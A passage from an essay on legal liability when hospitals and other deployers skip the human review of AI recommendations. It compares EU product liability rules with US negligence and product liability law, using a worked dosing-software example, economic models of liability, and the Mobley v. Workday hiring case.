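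Under Article 9, once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules designed to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Those rules will probably include the AI Act's design requirements once they apply. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

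Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that contributed to the damage doesn't reduce a developer's liability to the victim, but the victim's own fault can. Article 15 prevents a developer from limiting that liability by contract, so a disclaimer in a hospital's terms of use can't defeat a patient's claim. The disclaimer might still influence the level of safety that people could expect.

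A patient may also be able to sue several companies. If a software supplier builds another company's model into its product and the model makes the product defective, each company can be liable for the full amount of her damages. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, as most leading AI developers are, its importer or authorised representative can also be liable for the full amount.

### A hospital that drops the check

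Suppose a private hospital buys software that recommends doses of a blood thinner and first went on sale in 2027. The instructions require a pharmacist to check every dose. During a hiring freeze, the hospital starts sending the recommendations straight to the ward without the check. The software misreads the units in one laboratory's results and recommends three times the right dose. A patient bleeds badly, has €300,000 in lost earnings and care costs, and sues the developer.

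She has a strong case. People can expect dosing software to read units correctly, and a court might presume a defect because the malfunction was obvious. Bleeding is a typical result of such an overdose, so the court would also presume that the defect caused it. The developer will point out that a pharmacist would have stopped the dose, but under Article 13 that doesn't reduce the €300,000 it owes her.

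The patient could instead sue the hospital under national law, or sue both, though she couldn't collect compensation twice for the same loss. If the hospital's insurer paid her first, it might take over her claim against the developer.

After paying, the developer will want the hospital to contribute. Article 14 gives the developer a right of recourse only against other companies that are liable under the directive, such as the maker of a faulty component. A hospital that only used the software isn't one of them, so the developer must rely on national law or on an indemnity in its contract. The table is based on the assumption that a court would hold the hospital 60 per cent responsible.

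| After the patient has received €300,000 | Developer bears | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| National law lets the developer recover the hospital's share | €120,000 | €180,000 |
| The contract caps the hospital's contribution at €50,000 | €250,000 | €50,000 |
| The hospital can't pay | €300,000 | €0 |

Article 13 therefore protects the patient but somewhat weakens the hospital's incentive to keep the pharmacist's check. If the developer pays the patient first and recovers little from the hospital, the hospital saves the pharmacist's time while the developer bears most of the loss. But the directive also gives the developer a reason to care whether the check takes place. In the first section's example, careful review became worthwhile for the two companies together once they bore more than 32 per cent of the harm. For injuries like this one, they would pass that point if about one in three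 victims obtained full compensation. Many victims may not obtain it, because a patient has to realise that software contributed to her injury.

### If the software was safe when used as instructed

Now suppose the software reads every unit correctly but recommends an unsafe dose once in 500 cases, as its instructions disclose. The developer argues that the product is as safe as anyone could expect when a competent pharmacist checks each dose. If the court agrees, the product is not defective and the developer owes nothing.

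The patient's best reply is that skipping the check was a reasonably foreseeable use. The developer knew that hospitals are short of staff, and it could have made the software withhold each dose until a pharmacist confirmed it. The developer would answer that it sold the software to professionals with a clear instruction. The directive requires courts to consider both the instructions and foreseeable use but doesn't rank them, and no court has yet ruled on this under the new rules. The more evidence there is that deployers drop a certain kind of review, the weaker a developer's defence that it assumed they would keep it.

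If she loses that argument, the patient has to sue the hospital under national law, where she will usually need to prove that its carelessness caused her injury. Causation could be difficult to prove, especially if the check the hospital removed was not very effective. If pharmacists catch only a third of such errors, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did with AI-drafted messages, the hospital can argue that the check would probably have missed this one too.

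The AI Act wouldn't help her much either. Because the software went on sale before August 2028, Article 26 doesn't apply to the hospital's use of it unless the developer has significantly changed the design. If the software had gone on sale later, skipping the check would probably breach Article 26, and she could use the breach as evidence of carelessness.

A separate EU proposal on AI liability addressed claims like hers. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a deployer's failure to use or monitor a high-risk system as instructed had caused the AI's output. That presumption might not have helped her, because the hospital's failure came after the output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

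The result could change again if the software had a built-in confirmation step and the hospital's engineers removed it. If removing it counts as a substantial modification outside the developer's control, the hospital becomes a manufacturer under Article 8 and is liable for the defect it created. But under the directive, a modification is within the developer's control if the developer authorised it. A developer that sells dosing software with a setting to turn off the pharmacist's check may therefore remain liable when a hospital uses that setting.

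## American liability law: who pays when a review is skipped

In the EU, a developer whose defective software injures a patient owes her full compensation even if a hospital dropped the check that would have caught the error. In the US, liability for injuries is mostly state law, much of it made by judges, and the result can depend on the state and on the kind of claim the patient brings.

Suppose the hospital with the dosing software were American. The developer instructed it to have a pharmacist check every dose, but knew from its support staff that many hospitals don't. The software misreads a laboratory's units, nobody checks the dose, and the error costs the patient $300,000 in lost earnings and care. She could sue the hospital, the developer or both.

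### Negligence

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Courts often decide what was reasonable using the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to people who oversee AI.

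This is the inequality from the opening section without *s*, because a court counts all the harm to the patient, not just the deployer's share. In that section's example, a careful review costs $6 and prevents $25 of harm, so a deployer that drops it is negligent. A deployer that switches to a quick glance is probably negligent too, since it saves $4 and lets through another $12.50 of harm. A deployer that cuts review because the AI has become accurate enough has a good defence, provided it measured the error rate first.

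Htin thinks the formula fails for some medical AI. If a model finds tumours from patterns that no doctor can see, a doctor can't verify its output however much the hospital spends, so *B* approaches infinity and a court might find that nobody was negligent. That conclusion seems too strong, because the hospital could still compare the model's past findings with biopsy results, or stop using it.

The developer could also take precautions, such as making the software withhold each dose until a pharmacist confirms it. If that feature costs $50,000 to build and would prevent even one $300,000 injury, leaving it out looks careless. The developer's knowledge of how often hospitals skip the check matters, because *P* is much higher if many do than if few do.

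The patient never bought anything from the developer, but the lack of a direct sale hasn't protected manufacturers since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Buick had bought a faulty wheel from another company and sold the car through a dealer, yet it had to compensate the injured driver. According to the summary in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, the rule covers dangerous products that customers will use "without inspection". A developer could reply that its instructions require customers to inspect every output, but that reply is weak if the developer knows they don't.

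The developer might also argue that the hospital's carelessness caused the injury. Courts generally reject this argument when the defendant could have foreseen the carelessness, though a jury may still put part of the blame on the hospital.

### Defects, warnings and misuse

A product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective. Courts often look to the Restatement, a summary of the law by judges, lawyers and academics at the American Law Institute. Its 1998 version, quoted by Polinsky and Shavell (2010), makes the seller of a defective product "subject to liability for harm to persons or property caused by the defect". American courts haven't settled whether all software counts as a product, so some claims over AI may fail at the start.

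Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The confirmation step is an obvious candidate for that alternative. The developer could argue that the step would slow urgent treatment, and the court would then have to weigh the delay against the injuries prevented.

A product can also be defective because of poor warnings. If the developer knew that the software sometimes misread units, it should have warned pharmacists to look for that error, not just to "check every dose."

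States differ on whether a good warning excuses a design that depends on people obeying it. The 1965 Restatement let a seller assume that users would read and heed its warnings, which is close to what AI developers assume about human review. Under the 1998 version, a seller must adopt a safer design where one is reasonable, and can't rely instead on a warning that leaves a significant risk. In states that follow the 1998 version, a developer's own records of hospitals skipping the review would be damaging evidence.

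Using the software without a pharmacist is a kind of misuse. Misuse usually defeats a claim only if the seller couldn't have foreseen it, and this developer did foresee it. In many states, though, foreseeable misuse can still reduce the developer's share of the damages.

### When a warning to the doctor is enough

Under the learned intermediary rule, makers of prescription drugs and medical devices can usually satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. The rule makes sense because the doctor knows the patient, can weigh the risks and decides whether to use the product. A developer of clinical AI would probably try to rely on it, though whether it applies to such software is unsettled.

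The rule has an exception that fits nominal review well. Under the 1998 Restatement, a manufacturer must warn patients directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that health professionals won't be in a position to reduce the risk. Courts developed the idea in cases about mass vaccination, where no doctor considered patients individually. A clinic whose doctors approve AI recommendations after two seconds arguably gives patients no more protection than those vaccination programs did.

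Warning the patient would often do little good, however, because someone in a hospital bed can't work out whether a dose of blood thinner is right. If the developer knows that nobody will check the dose, a confirmation step would help the patient more than a leaflet.

### When the deployer can't pay

A deployer with too little money to lose can ignore even a well-designed liability rule. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes how a party with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Such a party therefore takes too little care, and may take up activities it would reject if it had to pay their full cost.

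In the opening example, a deployer that bears all of the harm saves $25 by spending $6 on a careful review, while one that bears a fifth loses $1. It breaks even at 24 per cent, because 24 per cent of $25 is $6. (When a quick glance is also available, the deployer needs to bear 32 per cent before it prefers the careful review.)

A legal cap on damages can move a wealthy deployer below that point. Each error in the example does $10,000 of harm. If the law capped compensation at $2,000 per victim, the deployer would bear 20 per cent of the harm, and the review would cost it more than it saved. The review would save the deployer money only if the cap were above $2,400. Many states cap some damages in medical malpractice cases, most often those for pain and suffering, so the caps reduce liability most where patients suffer badly but lose little income.

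These figures assume strict liability, under which the deployer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell showed that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a party that takes proper care is not liable. The careful review in the example still misses half the errors, but under negligence the deployer wouldn't have to pay for the harm they cause.

| Share of harm the deployer can be made to pay | Saving from a $6 careful review, strict liability | Saving from a $6 careful review, negligence |
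|---|---|---|
| 100% | $25.00 | $50.00 |
| 24% | $6.00 | $12.00 |
| 20% | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 12% | $3.00 | $6.00 |

At one fifth, a deployer under negligence law would choose the careful review. It would cost $6, compared with $9.50 for a glance and the resulting liability, or $10 for no review.

That advantage depends on courts making a careless deployer pay for every error. In practice, the victim usually has to show that a careful review would probably have caught the error that harmed them. If courts apply this rule perfectly, the deployer pays only for the errors that careful review would have caught, and the break-even share returns to 24 per cent. If everyone knows that reviewers catch only a third of errors, as in Biro's simulation, each victim may struggle to show that review would probably have helped, and the deployer might pay none of them. Some states let medical patients recover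 damages for a lost chance of a better outcome, which reduces this problem.

Insurance doesn't fully solve the problem of deployers with few assets either. If Shavell's party with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne, so it may sensibly buy less cover or none. A legislature could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe it, and weakens the incentive to take care when they can't. Insurers would find it hard to observe how attentive a pharmacist is unless they planted errors.

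Requiring minimum assets has a different drawback, because it can exclude small parties that would have been careful. For example, a rule limiting clinical AI to well-funded clinics would shut out some rural clinics that review every output.

### When the developer should cover the shortfall

Shavell also suggested extending liability to other parties that have money and can control the one causing harm. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier worked out when a product's manufacturer should be such a party. They considered products that can hurt third parties, such as guns and lawnmowers, and that the manufacturer can make safer and the user can handle more carefully.

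If users can pay for all the harm they cause, making them alone liable gives the best result, because they then take proper care and buy the product only if it is worth its full cost, including the harm. They will also pay extra for safety features that save them money later, so competing manufacturers supply those features. A hospital that knew it would pay for every overdose would want the confirmation step and would keep the pharmacist.

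This argument requires users to anticipate what they will owe, and Hay and Spier note that it may fail if users misjudge the risk. A hospital that believes its dosing software never makes mistakes won't pay more for a safer version, however rich it is.

If users can't pay for the harm they cause, they take too little care, buy too much of the product and see no reason to pay for safety features. For this case, Hay and Spier recommend what they call residual-manufacturer liability, in which the user pays as much as it can and the manufacturer pays the rest. Users still take too little care, since their own share hasn't changed. But the manufacturer has a reason to build in safety, and the product's price rises to reflect the harm, which discourages uses that aren't worth the harm.

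In a footnote, Hay and Spier say that similar results hold if users have plenty of money but are seldom held responsible, so the argument extends well beyond small clinics. A large health insurer can afford to pay for its wrongful denials, but few patients appeal and fewer sue, so it may respond to liability much as a company with no money would.

Their model assumes that manufacturers can't control how people use the product after the sale. AI developers have more control than a gun maker, since many run the AI on their own computers and can suspend a customer. But they usually can't tell whether anybody reads the outputs, so the assumption still holds for human review, the safeguard that matters most here.

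### What careful deployers would pay

Residual liability raises prices for everyone if the developer can't tell careful deployers from careless ones. Suppose nine in ten deployers review carefully and can pay for any harm that gets through. The other one does no review and can pay for only a fifth of the harm. In the opening example, unreviewed outputs do $50 of harm each on average, so the developer would owe $40 for each output it sells to a careless deployer. Spread over all its sales, that adds $4 to the price. Careful deployers pay this on top of their own reviews and liability.

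Higher prices can also drive careful users away. In an example from Hay and Spier, a product costs $10 to make. Of every 100 buyers, 99 cause no harm and value the product at $12.99, while one causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. None of the buyers can pay for harm they cause.

| | Users alone liable | Manufacturer pays the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $310 |
| Who buys | All 100 | Only the harmful buyer |
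| Total benefit after costs and harm | $296.02 | $0.01 |

With residual liability, the manufacturer would first need to charge $13 to cover the average harm. That is one cent more than the safe buyers will pay, so they leave, and the price must rise to $310 to cover the harm done by the one harmful buyer who remains. These numbers are deliberately extreme. If harmful buyers are more sensitive to price than safe ones, the harmful buyers leave first, and residual liability works better than liability on users alone.

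A higher price for AI may drive out careful deployers before careless ones. Suppose two clinics each gain $10 from an AI output before paying for review, and ignore the clinics' own legal costs. The careful clinic spends $6 on review, so it will pay at most $4 for the output, while the careless clinic will pay up to $10. A price rise of a few dollars would drive out the careful clinic first.

The problem shrinks if the developer can charge careless customers more. Hay and Spier found that residual liability works well when manufacturers can see which buyers are unable to pay damages and set prices accordingly. A developer could give a discount to deployers whose reviewers catch planted errors. Without such evidence, the developer might do better to supply everyone with a product that needs less review.

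### How American law divides the bill

American courts don't generally apply residual liability. As Hay and Spier wrote in 2005, courts had traditionally refused to hold a manufacturer liable when a user harmed someone else with a product that worked as designed. If the product was defective, the result depends partly on how the state divides damages.

Suppose a jury finds the hospital 60 per cent at fault for the patient's $300,000 loss and the developer 40 per cent.

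| Rule | If the hospital can pay | If the hospital can pay nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | Hospital $180,000, developer $120,000 | Developer $120,000, patient left with $180,000 |
| Patient may collect everything from either | Hospital $180,000, developer $120,000, once they have settled up | Developer $300,000 |
| Developer not liable | Hospital $300,000 | Patient left with $300,000 |
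| Residual liability | Hospital $300,000 | Developer $300,000 |

Joint and several liability, which lets the patient collect all her damages from either party, comes closest to residual liability when the hospital has no money. But it applies only if she proves that the developer was liable too. Many states have limited the rule, so a developer may owe only its own share, and the patient goes without the hospital's. Developers in those states have less reason to care whether their customers can pay.

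### Mobley v. Workday

The most advanced American lawsuit testing whether an AI supplier is liable for its customers' decisions is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. In 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour.

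Workday argued that it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Lin found that the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly claimed that employers let Workday reject applicants or move them forward, a task they would normally do themselves. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person given the same task.

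She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew, so it seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed, but his claims of disparate impact survived, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*. Disparate impact means that a practice disproportionately excludes one group, regardless of intent. In May 2025 Lin let people over 40 who had applied through Workday join a collective action on a preliminary basis. In June 2026 she mostly refused to dismiss newer claims under California law and the federal disability law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face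 California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says the claims are false and that its tools look only at job qualifications.

No court has found that the tools discriminated. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes. It argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of those people, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge its role only job by job. It also says that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The comparison shows that a rejection alone is poor evidence that the AI caused it, but it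 doesn't rule out discrimination by the software, since most people who join such a lawsuit have been rejected. Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027.

The argument about recruiters is strongest if they actually make the decisions, so it depends on an assumed safeguard. SGR Law's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* says that the court emphasised Mobley's claims of automated decisions without meaningful human oversight. Chang argues that a vendor should count as an agent when recruiters are free to reject its recommendations but almost never do. Applicants could support such a claim with the vendor's own advertising, such as a promise to cut screening time by a stated percentage.

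This would give vendors a reason to care whether their customers actually review applications. As with coding agents, though, a high approval rate doesn't show whether anyone did the review. A court would need to know how long recruiters spent on each application and whether they saw the candidates the tool had ranked low.

The case fits Hay and Spier's footnote better than their main argument. Large employers can pay, but applicants often don't know that an employer used AI, so few sue. If the vendor were also liable, one lawsuit could cover decisions at hundreds of employers. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software.

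*Mobley* has limited reach outside employment because it depends on the words "any agent" in discrimination laws, which a patient given an overdose can't invoke. Chang would also exclude a vendor that supplies only a database and a developer that publishes a model for employers to run themselves, so the employer alone would be responsible in those cases.

### Laws against blaming the AI

Some states have barred defendants from blaming the AI. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't argue that it acted autonomously. In October 2026 Connecticut's SB 5 barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). California also changed its employment rules in October 2025, and Chang reports that they now define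 an employer's "agent" to include someone who performs the employer's traditional functions through an automated system.

AB 316 still allows a developer other defences, including that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, that its product didn't cause it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The developer can't blame the software for the patient's overdose, but it can blame the hospital for removing the pharmacist. If the hospital had kept a pharmacist who approved doses without reading them, both the developer and the hospital could blame her.

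### The reviewer who takes the blame

Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a human supervisor who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failures, even though she had little chance of preventing them. His main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly while the safety driver was watching a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that people who watch a mostly reliable system inevitably lose concentration, so they are likely to break a law that requires them to catch its rare failures.

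Reviewers can be blamed whichever way they decide. A social worker who overrules a risk score will have to explain herself if a child is hurt, but she may have to answer for discrimination if she follows it. She has good reason to follow the score, since she can then at least say she did what the system recommended.

The best reply is that the deployer decides how much time reviewers get and should answer for that decision. If a hospital gives a pharmacist 400 doses to check in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the hospital was careless in setting that workload, however hard she tried. American employers also generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so an employed pharmacist is unlikely to pay the $300,000 herself, though she may still lose her job or her licence. The rule often doesn't cover doctors who work as independent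 contractors.

Htin would make the deployer's duty more specific. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in charge of a high-risk system without designing the job around what people can do. It might have to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and train them on cases where the AI fails. This standard is more useful than asking whether a human was present, and a victim could prove a breach from training records and screenshots.

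He also wants courts to presume that a developer was negligent when its AI causes unexplained harm, unless it followed a recognised standard such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. That would help victims who can't discover how a model failed. But a developer could complete all the paperwork and still sell a product that depends on reviews it knows nobody does, so a court would have to consider both what the developer knew about its customers and whether it followed the standard.

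Holding deployers liable for staffing doesn't excuse the developer. The developer can speed up checks by showing the pharmacist the laboratory result next to the dose, and it may be the only party that sees the same failure at many hospitals, but it can't hire another pharmacist. In a lawsuit over a skipped check, the hospital's rosters and daily caseloads would often be better evidence of who was at fault than the pharmacist's memory of one dose.
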